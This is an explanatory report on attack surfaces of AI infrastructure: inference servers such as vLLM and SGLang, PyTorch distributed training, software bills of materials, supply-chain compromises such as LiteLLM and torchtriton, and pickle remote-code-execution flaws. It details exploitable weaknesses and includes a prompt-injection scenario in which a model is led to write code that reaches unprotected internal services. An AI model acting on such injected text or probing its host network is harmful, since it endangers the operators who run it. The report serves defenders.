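# Cyber attack surfaces of AI systems: inherited software flaws, zero-day exploits and what internal traffic reveals

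## What an AI system is made of and who attacks it

An AI system is a trained model plus everything that runs it. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing on its own. Other programs load it into memory, feed it text or images, spread the work over many machines and return the answers to users. These programs are ordinary software, built mostly on libraries that other people wrote, and they contain the usual kinds of mistakes. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) treats the AI as one component of a larger system, with further risks in the data pipelines, the hardware and the software supply chain.

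A defender first needs to map the system, usually through threat modelling. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* describes the steps in order: drawing the system's boundaries, naming what is worth protecting, tracing how data moves, and then listing what could go wrong. In a large AI system, tracing a single training step and a user's request to a finished model covers most of the data movement.

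### One request

The open-source programs vLLM and llm-d are good examples because their developers document them publicly. vLLM is an inference server, a program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. llm-d distributes requests across many copies of such a server in a cluster, which is a group of machines on one fast network. The large laboratories run their own equivalents, which probably have similar parts but certainly differ in detail.

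The request first reaches the gateway. Its outer part is a proxy, a web program that accepts HTTP requests from anyone who can reach its address. In llm-d, the proxy consults a second program, the endpoint picker, which handles admission, queuing and the choice of server. The picker runs in its own pod, the unit in which the cluster manager Kubernetes starts and stops programs (Griffith, 2026, *How llm-d routes model inference traffic on Amazon EKS*). It chooses a server based partly on load and partly on which server already holds the opening of the prompt in its KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. The picker therefore takes in data both from users, who send the requests, and from the inference servers, which report on their caches. KServe's *LLMInferenceService Architecture Deep Dive* describes these reports travelling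 over ZMQ, a general-purpose messaging library.

The inference server consists of several programs. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* divides it into an API server, which accepts the HTTP request and splits the text into tokens; an engine core, which contains the scheduler and decides what to compute next; and one worker process for each GPU. A machine with four GPUs typically runs six processes. Eight GPUs in four groups of two need seventeen processes, with every API server connected to every engine core. On each connection, one program reads bytes that another program sent, though users never see most of these connections.

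The API server takes in the most varied data of all these processes. A request can include a link to a picture, which the server then fetches, so a user can direct the server to addresses inside the private network unless the operator restricts the permitted domains. A request can also include embeddings, which are ready-made numerical representations of text or images. vLLM's *Security* warns that a payload of a few hundred bytes can declare a shape that unpacks into hundreds of gigabytes, so the server now checks the size first. Pictures, sound and video each need a decoder, which is usually a third-party library.

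The engine core sends work to the workers, which hold the weights and do the arithmetic. A worker sends its calculations to the GPU driver, the part of the operating system that controls the chip. The driver accepts memory requests and small compiled programs, and it runs with the operating system's privileges, so a mistake in the driver can do more damage than the same mistake in a worker.

Operators of large models often split a request between two groups of workers. One group reads the prompt (prefill) and the other writes the answer token by token (decode). llm-d chooses a worker from each group and coordinates the transfer of the cache between them. *Distributed Inference with llm-d and Kubernetes*, a slide deck by Cardace, shows the prefill worker finishing and returning a description of where its cache blocks lie. The decode worker then pulls the blocks directly from the other GPU's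 memory by RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. The network carries memory locations and raw numbers, and security software on the host's processor has little chance to inspect the transfer. Operators still have a strong reason to accept the extra channel, because Cardace reports roughly 50% better latency from the split for prompt-heavy work on one 120-billion-parameter model.

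According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow*, which documents its Dynamo serving system, new tokens stream back to the frontend, which turns them into text and delivers them to the client.

### One training step

In training, the heavy traffic runs between the workers themselves. In the simplest arrangement each of N workers holds a full copy of the weights, θ, and takes a different slice of the training data. A data loader reads files from storage and decodes them. The training framework, often PyTorch, measures the model's error on the slice and computes a gradient, gᵢ, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the error changes. A communication library then averages the gradients over the network, and every worker applies the same update with a small step size η:

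$$\bar g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\bar g$$

All copies stay identical, and the cycle starts again. From time to time a worker writes the weights to storage as a checkpoint, which another program will later read back. (The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so their operators also divide the weights among machines, which adds more traffic of the same general kind.)

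Each worker accepts long arrays of numbers from other workers, and plain averaging doesn't check where a number came from. In a group of a thousand, each worker normally contributes a thousandth of the result, but one running altered software can multiply its contribution by any factor.

The workers also need to find one another and exchange commands, which they do through PyTorch's distributed features. According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, for the sake of speed these features perform no authorization checks, encrypt nothing, accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive. Anyone with access to the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the person who started the training. The maintainers intend these features only for closed internal networks. vLLM uses the same library for serving, even on a single machine, and there PyTorch's coordination service listens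 on every network interface by default, so a firewall has to provide the missing protection.

### The basic terms

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. One example from the summer of 2026 is in vLLM, whose operators can require an API key, a kind of password, from every caller. From version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, a caller could get past that check. CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026) traces the cause to Starlette, a web library beneath vLLM, and to Starlette's reliance on the web servers beneath it. The security firm X41 found the problem while auditing source code. An *exploit* is a method or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case a request written so that the key check does not apply.

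A *CVE* is the public identifier of a reported vulnerability, and a *severity score* rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 on fixed criteria. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives this flaw a score of 9.1, "critical", because an attacker can reach it over a network with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by a victim. The score rates the flaw in general, and the risk to each operator depends on the installation. According to CIRCL, for example, a vLLM server behind a standards-conforming web server is not affected.

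A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no fix because the maintainer doesn't know about it yet. The key-check flaw was a zero-day until the auditors reported it, and a request that used it before then would have been a zero-day exploit.

*Remote code execution* means running commands of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network. *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, describes an example in the vLLM service that transfers the cache between machines. The service turned the bytes it received back into program objects (deserialisation), using a format that can carry instructions. Operators could set the service to listen only on a private address, but the underlying PyTorch component listened on all network interfaces regardless.

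The *attack surface* is every point where an attacker can send data to a system, read data from it or change it. Along the request's path, it includes the public address, the picture link, the media decoders and each internal connection. Its extent is easy to underestimate. In vLLM, for example, the API key protects only certain groups of web addresses. The same server answers requests to others without a key, including some that pause the service or replace the model's weights. The maintainers advise placing the server behind a proxy that allows requests only to a short list of addresses.

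A *side channel* leaks information through size, timing or load instead of through the content of a message. If the opening of a prompt is already in a shared cache, the first token of the answer comes sooner, so one customer can guess at another's prompt and check the guess by timing the response. vLLM cites research in which eight tokens were enough to tell a cache hit from a miss with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

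Even the first of these definitions can be disputed. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* describes remote code execution through deserialisation in PyTorch up to version 2.4.1, and notes that several parties reject the entry because PyTorch's distributed computing is meant to behave this way. The maintainers documented the behaviour, but an attacker who reaches the port can still use it. A defender who counted only undisputed CVEs would miss the largest opening for attack in the training step. The public record also has gaps, and Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes the CVE system and the US database linked to it as under severe strain.

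### Flaws in the software, weaknesses in the model

Developers can fix a coding mistake such as the one in vLLM's key check by publishing a new version, which removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. PyTorch's distributed features are open by design, so no new version is due to remove them, but an operator can still keep strangers away from them with a firewall. Models have a different kind of weakness. A web page can contain a sentence that a model mistakes for an instruction from its user (prompt injection), even when the code has no errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, an opinion piece, compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as the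 same stream of text, and its usefulness depends on following what it reads there.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, is the fullest recent attempt to classify such weaknesses. It covers a generative model part by part, from the training data and the splitting of text into tokens to the transformer layers and user interfaces, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from software flaws in that they arise from the data, from statistical learning and from trade-offs in what the developers optimised. Many can be only partly patched, and they can persist from one model version to the next. The remedies are therefore safeguards in the design, checks on where data came from and continuous monitoring. The researchers find the greatest overall risk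 in the training data, but their ranking compares the components of AI systems only with one another. It does not show that poisoned data endangers a given operator more than an unpatched library on the same machine.

Other bodies also separate attacks on machine learning from conventional security. The US standards institute NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy in November of attacks on machine learning, especially on models that act through tools. Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* assumes that conventional security measures are in place and explicitly excludes the theft of a model through a flawed network device. This report covers the software around the model, which such documents leave to conventional security.

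An attacker can use a weakness in the model to reach a flaw in the software around it. vLLM can connect a model to a tool that runs code the model has written, inside a container that has no network isolation by default. A misleading prompt could lead the model to write code that contacts unprotected PyTorch services on the same network. Filtering prompts makes this less likely, but blocking the container's network access to those services prevents it.

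### What attackers want

Theft of the weights has been studied the most, because anyone who copies the file has the product of the whole training run. RAND's 2024 report on the subject, as summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, counts 38 attack vectors in nine categories. One category, running unauthorised code, includes both flaws with an available patch and zero-days. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) covers one of a series of security levels for weights and addresses 31 attack vectors, a different set from the 31 classes of Alhajjar and colleagues.

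Other attackers want the hardware, because GPUs are expensive and anyone who can submit work without a key can use them for free. Some want user data, since prompts, uploaded documents and answers all pass through the API server in readable form. Finally, criminals, rivals or states may want to sabotage the system, which can involve stopping the service or quietly altering what the model does.

Security specialists usually sort harms by whether they affect confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data unaltered) or availability (keeping the system running). *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that work on weight theft protects confidentiality, that market forces take care of availability, and that integrity gets too little attention. The vLLM documentation only partly supports this. It describes a function that replaces the weights without requiring a key,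 which supports the complaint about integrity, but it also describes one that pauses the service without requiring a key, so market forces have not solved availability either.

### Where attackers start

An attacker on the internet sees the gateway and can send only what it accepts, but that can be enough. The newsletter Last Week in AI reported a critical flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, that could let an attacker take over the server with a single request containing a malicious video link. The attack combined a leak of memory contents with a bug in a video decoder. The decoder came bundled inside an image library, so few operators would have known they were running it.

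*A neighbouring tenant* is a legitimate customer whose requests share servers with other people's. Such a customer can carry out the timing attack on the cache. A simpler attack exploits a vLLM feature that lets customers label an uploaded file with their own identifier to avoid processing it repeatedly. A customer who deliberately reuses someone else's identifier receives output derived from that person's file, without breaking into anything. Random identifiers and a secret per customer prevent this, but the secret is optional and off by default.

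An attacker is much more dangerous with *one compromised machine inside the cluster*, whether through an earlier break-in or as an employee with a login. The attacker can then reach the unchecked PyTorch services. Many deployments also use Ray, a program that distributes work over machines and whose security model lets any user who can connect run code on every node. vLLM treats a whole Ray cluster as a single zone of trust and by default copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers, including any cloud storage passwords among them. Access to one machine can therefore expose the rest, which is why attackers who start elsewhere try to reach this position.

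The fourth position is *the supply of packages*. The attacker plants code in a library that the operator will install, and never connects to the cluster. According to Last Week in AI, versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a widely used training framework, were compromised this way on 30 April 2026. The planted code runs with the privileges of whichever program loads it, and in a training job that program already has the weights in memory. No firewall rule at the gateway applies to it. The operator's best chance of noticing is to know exactly which package versions are on the machines.

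## Listing the software an AI system depends on

When an engineer installs a program on a modern server, a package manager such as pip, the usual installer for Python software, selects the other software that the program needs. Nobody lists the server's full contents by hand, so a defender who wants to know what is on the machines has to start with how the package manager makes that selection.

### How one name becomes hundreds

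A *dependency* is software that a program needs to run. When an engineer installs vLLM with pip, pip reads a metadata file that lists vLLM's direct dependencies and often restricts their versions. It normally picks the newest release of each that meets the restrictions, reads the metadata for those releases, and repeats the process until it finds no new dependencies. Those it finds after the first round are *transitive* dependencies, which vLLM needs only because other dependencies need them.

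An ordinary Python installation holds one version of each package, so the restrictions from all branches apply at once. For example, vLLM (2026) accepts any version of the numerical library numpy but only version 0.65.0 of numba, which works only with some versions of numpy. When two restrictions conflict, pip tries an older release of one of the packages.

Version 0.21.0 of vLLM, released on 15 May 2026, has 69 direct dependencies. (Newer versions, up to at least 0.29.0, have followed.) The developers fixed an exact version for 16 of them and set an upper version limit for five more. The other 48 have no upper limit, so two engineers who run the same install command a month apart can end up with different software.

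Starlette, the web library behind the flaw in vLLM's key check, is not among the 69. vLLM depends on it indirectly through FastAPI, the toolkit it uses to build its web interface. vLLM also requires FastAPI's "standard" extras, which include an email address checker and the library that checker needs to look up domain names. An inference server has no obvious use for either. The same extras install a command-line tool for FastAPI's own hosting service, which brings in an error-reporting company's client software.

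All of these appear in NVIDIA's *Package Index* for one of its inference containers, which lists 170 Python packages and about 195 from Ubuntu Linux, including a C compiler, the Perl language and an SSH server for remote logins. Chainguard's *vllm-openai*, a page about a ready-made vLLM container image, lists 617 packages, though some software appears twice, as the original project and as the package built from it. The lists describe different builds, so they don't give an exact growth rate, but they show that vLLM's developers chose only a small part of what an operator installs. When Chainguard matched its image against known vulnerabilities, one resulting list had six entries, all in SQLite, Perl, Python and the build tool setuptools rather than in vLLM's own code.

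### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable record of a dependency tree. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner agencies, lists the fields each entry should contain, including the component's name, version, producer and licence, an identifier for looking it up in databases, its relation to other components, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. The 2021 US guidance asked only for top-level dependencies, while the new document asks for all of them, including transitive ones, which are the dependencies of other dependencies. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author must state whether the information is unknown or withheld, and a field marked unknown shows defenders where to look next.

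A software bill of materials (SBOM) is most useful when somebody reports a new vulnerability. An operator can search it for the affected component in seconds, even if that component is one like Starlette that no engineer on the team chose to install. CISA also expects that recipients who do not find the component on the list can conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them.

CISA's document adds no fields specific to AI. It refers readers instead to guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had published in May and that CISA co-wrote. That guidance builds on an outline from the previous year, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It keeps the ordinary SBOM and extends it to models and datasets. The fields for a model include a hash of the weights file, the training methods, and the lineage, meaning the earlier model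 that developers fine-tuned or distilled to make this one. The fields for a dataset include where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and how sensitive it is. Further fields cover the flow of data between components and to outside services, the hardware and firmware, the security controls, and the system's performance.

The lineage field is probably the most valuable addition. If researchers find a planted behaviour in a widely used base model, an operator can look up which of its own models descend from it. The hash can only show that a weights file is the one the producer released, not whether the model was poisoned before release.

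The G7 guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) is voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to provide one, according to CISA. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including a field for how autonomously a system acts, which would help in judging the damage from a break-in, but left it out for now. The French agency ANSSI expects the guidance to be revised as the technology changes, according to its page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

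### What the lists leave out

CISA infers that a system is safe if the vulnerable software is missing from the system's software list. This holds only if the list is complete, and such lists routinely omit several kinds of software.

*Copied source code* is the hardest to find, because tools that generate SBOMs mostly read package metadata, and a function pasted from another project has none. CISA advises SBOM authors to record such code as if it were a separate component, which works only if someone remembers the copying. Code bundled as a whole package is easier to find. In NVIDIA's list, four Python packages appear in two versions each, most likely because setuptools carries its own copies with their metadata intact. The video decoder in the vLLM takeover was harder to find, since a Python package list shows only the image library that contains it.

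*Drivers and firmware* lie outside the container that most tools examine. NVIDIA's list includes torchvision, an add-on to PyTorch, but omits PyTorch itself, the GPU driver and the CUDA libraries through which PyTorch uses the GPU. The driver belongs to the host machine, and all containers there share it. The GPUs, the network cards and the server's management controller also contain firmware, which runs at a lower level than the driver. The G7 guidance has a place for firmware and for a link to a separate hardware list, if one exists.

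*Build tools* such as compilers, test programs and security scanners help produce a package without becoming part of it. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate, so the list can omit a tool that runs only during the build. Such a tool can still alter the product or steal the passwords used to publish it.

*Internal mirrors* are an organisation's own copies of a public package index. A software bill of materials (SBOM) entry that gives only a package's name and version doesn't show which server supplied the file, and a mirror can keep serving a release after the public index has deleted it. Comparing the file's hash with the one in the public index shows whether the file was changed, as long as the index still has the original. To find components missing from the SBOM, CISA suggests tools that examine the installed binaries.

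### The chance of at least one unknown flaw

A complete list would still say nothing about flaws that nobody has reported. Suppose a system has *n* components and each has the same probability *p* of containing a serious unknown flaw. One component is free of such flaws with probability 1 − *p*. If the components are independent, all of them are free with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{at least one flaw}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

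For 200 components and *p* = 0.01, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Nobody has measured *p* for these packages, so the values here only illustrate how the risk grows.

| Number of components | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 69 (vLLM's direct dependencies) | 7% | 50% |
| 170 (Python packages in NVIDIA's container) | 16% | 82% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 617 (packages in Chainguard's image) | 46% | 99.8% |

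Removing packages helps a great deal if flaws are rare. At *p* = 0.001, cutting 617 packages to 200 lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 46% to 18%. At *p* = 0.01, halving the number of packages in the same image lowers the chance only from 99.8% to about 95%, so the operator should assume that a serious flaw is present and limit what an attacker could do with it. The formula also counts flaws that no attacker can reach. The email checker in an inference server may well be flawed, but the flaw is of little use to an attacker if nothing ever passes the checker an address.

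The weakest assumption is that flaws are independent. Components share code, programming habits and maintainers, so their flaws occur together, as in ShadowMQ, a set of flaws that spread when developers copied the same code from one AI project into others. Suppose the 200 components fall into 40 groups of five, and the five members of a group are either all flawed or all sound. With *p* still at 0.01, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The expected number of flawed components is two with or without this grouping. Shared code therefore makes a system with no flaws more likely, but an attacker who finds a flaw can use it in five places. That may be worse for an operator who relies on several different inference servers for redundancy.

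### How attackers tamper with packages

A package can contain accidental flaws or code that an attacker added deliberately. In an attack called dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package on the public index, PyPI, under the same name as a company's private package. Companies often keep private packages on their own index and let pip search PyPI as well. Pip gives neither index priority and normally installs the highest version it finds, so it can install the attacker's package if that package has a higher version number.

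In December 2022, an attacker got malicious code into installations of PyTorch's nightly builds, the daily test versions, without breaking into PyTorch's systems. The builds depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index, and the attacker registered the same name on PyPI. Between 25 and 30 December, people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip received the attacker's package. When a program loaded it, the package collected details of the machine, environment variables, SSH keys and other files from the user's home directory, and sent them out inside DNS queries, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. The stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name on PyPI.

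In a second method, the attacker steals a maintainer's account or publishing password and releases a new version of a genuine package. The package name and index are both correct, so neither would cause an installer to reject it.

An attacker can also compromise the build, the process that turns source code into a finished package. In a well-known case from early 2024, a person who had earned the trust of the project behind xz, a compression tool, and become a maintainer published releases with a hidden back door. Part of the back door was only in the release archives, not in the public source repository, so a reviewer who read the repository would have missed that part. NVIDIA's list contains a trace of the attack. It gives the version of xz as "5.6.1+really5.4.5", a packager's notation for going back to 5.4.5 after 5.6.1.

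### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call models from many providers. A machine that runs it usually holds API keys for several of those providers, which makes the machine an attractive target.

The attack began in another project, Trivy, a scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier in March, and on 23 March a contributor to the oss-security mailing list warned that the damage was still growing. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated code-scanning pipeline. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably used credentials stolen through Trivy, and initial evidence suggested that they uploaded packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, also linked the attack to Trivy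 on the mailing list on 24 March, the day the malicious packages appeared.

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with the added code in LiteLLM's gateway program. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. It added a file of a type that Python reads every time it starts, so the malicious code ran whenever any Python program ran on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. The code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

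FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, found it because a mistake by the attackers made the start-up file launch more and more processes until a machine at the company crashed. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48. The attackers then tried to slow the response. Hundreds of bots spammed the public discussion of the problem, and somebody used the project owner's account to close the discussion.

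The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the English health service, reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39, and Integrity360 gives the same quarantine time. Forty minutes from the first upload would end at 11:19, half an hour before the reported discovery, so at least one of these times must be wrong. An operator checking old installation logs should use the longest window. LiteLLM does this in its own advice, which is that anyone who installed or upgraded the package with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 should check for the bad versions. LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* reports that the team and PyPI had deleted those versions by 16:00.

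Exposure depended mostly on how people installed LiteLLM. Those who installed it with pip without specifying a version could receive the malicious release. So could people who never installed it themselves but used an agent framework that included it as an unpinned transitive dependency. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it pins its dependencies. People who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were also safe, as were those who installed from the source repository, which the attackers had not altered.

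LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen, since deleting the package does not protect passwords that have already been copied. It replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in the security firm Mandiant and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March from a rebuilt pipeline. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) now records both malicious versions, so an operator with a complete list of past installations can search it for them, though the same search would probably have found nothing on the morning of 24 March.

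Trivy's role in the attack is a problem for anyone who relies on SBOMs. The attackers apparently got in through this scanner, which the LiteLLM project had installed to improve its security. A list of LiteLLM's runtime dependencies would not normally have included it.

### Pins, hashes, signatures and waiting

*Pinning* means fixing the exact version of a package, and it protected the users of LiteLLM's container image. It works properly only if it covers the whole dependency tree. Pinning vLLM to 0.21.0 also fixes the versions of 16 other packages through vLLM's own restrictions, but dozens more can still change at the next installation. Developers therefore use a lock file, which records the exact version of every package that the resolver chose. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. The flaw in vLLM's key check affects versions before 0.22.0, so a server pinned to 0.21.0 will have it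 until somebody changes the pin.

A lock file can also hold a *hash* of each package. PyPI publishes a SHA-256 hash for every file, a 256-bit value computed from the file's contents, and for practical purposes no attacker can make a different file with the same hash. An installer that checks hashes rejects a file that was altered on a mirror or in transit. It would also have rejected the false torchtriton if the user had recorded the hash of the real one. But PyPI computes the hash from whatever the uploader sends, so the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.7 had a correct hash, and an engineer who created a lock file that morning would have recorded the malicious version as the one to install.

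Comparing a package with its source repository can expose code that an attacker added after the package left the repository, which a hash check can miss. After the attack, LiteLLM's team computed the hashes of its last 20 PyPI releases, searched each release for signs of the malware and compared its contents with the matching state of the source repository. This comparison would not help if the attacker had changed the repository itself.

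A *signature* lets users check that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file, but it protects only those who do check. LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, and it advises users to take the checking key from a fixed point in the project's history, so that a later intruder can't swap in another key. PyPI supports a related record called an attestation, which PyPI's *vllm 0.29.0* describes as a verifiable record of how a file was built or published. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishing, in which an approved build service proves its identity for each upload, so nobody has to store a long-lived password that a thief could use. vLLM's maintainers did not use it for version 0.27.1 or 0.29.0. Even with Trusted Publishing, an attacker inside the approved build service could publish with a valid identity.

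The last precaution is to install only releases that are at least a week old, which gives others time to discover a malicious one first. Waiting a single day would have been enough to avoid both bad versions of LiteLLM, but even a week would not have helped with xz, whose back door went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also depends on other people installing early and noticing trouble, and FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM malware only because it was badly written.

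Delaying updates is also risky, because many new releases fix vulnerabilities that attackers already know about. vLLM's developers published 15 releases between 1 January and 15 May 2026, about one every nine days, so an operator who always waits a week runs outdated software most of the time. A sensible policy is to delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes early, after someone has reviewed the changes. To follow it, the operator has to know which installed versions contain a reported flaw.

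## Checking libraries and protocols for inherited flaws

When an operator compares the list of installed versions with a database of reported flaws, many of the matches will concern code that no attacker can reach, and flaws without a database entry won't appear at all. Four questions about each component help with both problems:

1. What data from outside does it parse, that is, take apart according to the rules of some format?
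2. Who can reach it?
3. Does it check who is calling?
4. With what rights does it run?

On a vLLM server, for example, a flaw in the email address checker can wait if nothing uses the checker. A flaw in the video decoder is urgent even if its severity score is moderate, because the decoder parses files made by strangers and anyone who can send a request can reach it. The decoder has no information about who sent a file, and it runs with the permissions of the API server, which handles every customer's prompts.

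Defenders can answer the first and third questions from the source code, at least for a given version and configuration. The second answer depends on the installation and can change whenever somebody edits a firewall rule or copies a start command from a guide, so defenders have to check it on the running machines by listing which programs listen for connections and on which addresses.

### Why reading a pickle can run code

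Pickle is Python's built-in format for turning the objects in a program's memory into bytes and back. It handles almost any object with a single function call.

A pickle is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Some instructions put numbers or text on a stack. Another looks up a function by name, and another calls that function with the values on the stack and keeps the result. The format needs such calls because Python can rebuild many objects only by calling the function that constructs them. But the format doesn't limit these calls to harmless functions. Whoever writes the pickle chooses the function and its inputs, so they can choose one that runs operating system commands.

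The call happens while Python is still reading the message, so inspecting the finished object comes too late to prevent it. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles the disclosure of software flaws, strongly discourages the use of pickle for this reason. It recommends formats such as JSON, which can express text, numbers and lists but has no instruction for calling a function, or msgpack, a similar format that is compact and binary. Programmers who switch have to write code to rebuild their objects from these plain values, which pickle does automatically.

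For a component that reads pickles from the network, the answer to the first question is almost enough to judge the risk. A stranger can do anything the component has permission to do, unless something blocks the stranger's message before pickle reads it.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, examined the code of Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. They found that it used recv_pyobj, a function from the Python version of the messaging library ZMQ, on a network socket, a point where a program accepts connections. Because the function passes incoming messages to pickle and the socket required no password, anyone who could connect could run code on the server. Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024, and the flaw became CVE-2024-50050.

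The researchers then searched other inference servers and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo published the whole case in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution* traces the pattern to Meta's code. But Oligo documents copying only from vLLM to SGLang and from both to Max Server, and its researchers first noticed the problem in Llama Stack. Meta's and vLLM's developers could have made the same mistake independently, since the function is convenient and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about it.

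The projects responded in different ways:

| Project | CVE | State of the ShadowMQ flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in October 2024 with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Fixed in May 2025 by making a newer engine the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in May 2025 with a keyed check on messages |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed in June 2025 with msgpack |
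| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | None | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |
| SGLang | None in Oligo's report | Incomplete fixes in November 2025, more pickle flaws in 2026 |

The fixes do not give equal protection. JSON and msgpack remove the instructions from the message. With NVIDIA's keyed check, an HMAC, the sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver computes the code again and rejects the message if the two differ. This stops attackers without the key from getting a message through to pickle, but not attackers who control a machine that holds the key. vLLM's fix protects only operators who moved to the newer engine.

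The severity scores also differ. According to BeyondMachines, Meta rated the Llama Stack flaw at 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk rated it at 9.3. Different assumptions probably explain the gap, since a score drops if the scorer assumes that the attacker needs an account first or that an attack does only limited damage. A team that patches everything above 9 at once and leaves the rest for the monthly update would treat this flaw as an emergency under Snyk's score and as routine under Meta's. The answers to the four questions don't depend on either score. Llama Stack parsed pickles, accepted connections over the network and didn't check who was connecting.

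Oligo also found thousands of ZMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of them clearly part of production inference servers. Many operators therefore expose a kind of socket that developers usually intend for internal traffic. The total is not a count of vulnerable AI servers, because ZMQ has many uses outside AI.

### Pickle in SGLang after ShadowMQ

The incomplete fixes in SGLang mattered because large companies use it. Oligo's list of adopters, taken from the project's own page, includes xAI, NVIDIA, LinkedIn and several big cloud providers. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center published three more pickle flaws in the project. Two were in network services, one that generates images and other media, and one that runs a model's encoder on separate machines. The third was in a script that replays crash records. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM framework RCE vulnerabilities* gives the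 two network flaws a score of 9.8, because the socket listened on every network interface by default and required no password. Servers that used neither of these optional features were not exposed to the network flaws. SGLang fixed all three flaws in version 0.5.10.

Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* then described three more code-execution flaws, two of them through deserialisation. One of them, CVE-2026-7301, shows how easily a defender can get the second question wrong. In the source code, the affected socket accepts connections only from its own machine by default. But every serving example in SGLang's installation guide, for Docker and the cloud platforms alike, opens the service to all interfaces. An auditor who read only the code would conclude that outsiders could not reach the socket, even though most people who followed the guide had opened it.

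On 16 July 2026 the CERT Coordination Center published a further notice, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), about a flaw in a backup system for models made up of many specialised parts, called experts. When an operator turns the system on, it opens a socket on an address that other machines can reach and reads pickles from anyone who connects. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.1. When the notice appeared, the maintainers had not replied to the CERT Coordination Center and no patch existed. They had started to move the code to msgpack, but SGLang still used pickle by default, so the notice advised operators to turn pickle off in the settings and close the socket to untrusted networks.

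New CVEs for ShadowMQ in SGLang kept appearing for at least eight months after Oligo described it. Each CVE covers one socket or script, so an operator who waits for CVEs learns about the flaws one at a time. Searching the source code for every call to pickle takes little effort and finds the candidates together, including any that have no CVE yet.

### Files that misstate their own size

Pickle can run code because its designers included instructions in the format. Other formats contain only data, but a mistake in the program that reads them can also let code run. Picture, video, model and dataset files usually consist of many pieces, each preceded by its length. An attacker who creates the file can set those lengths to any number.

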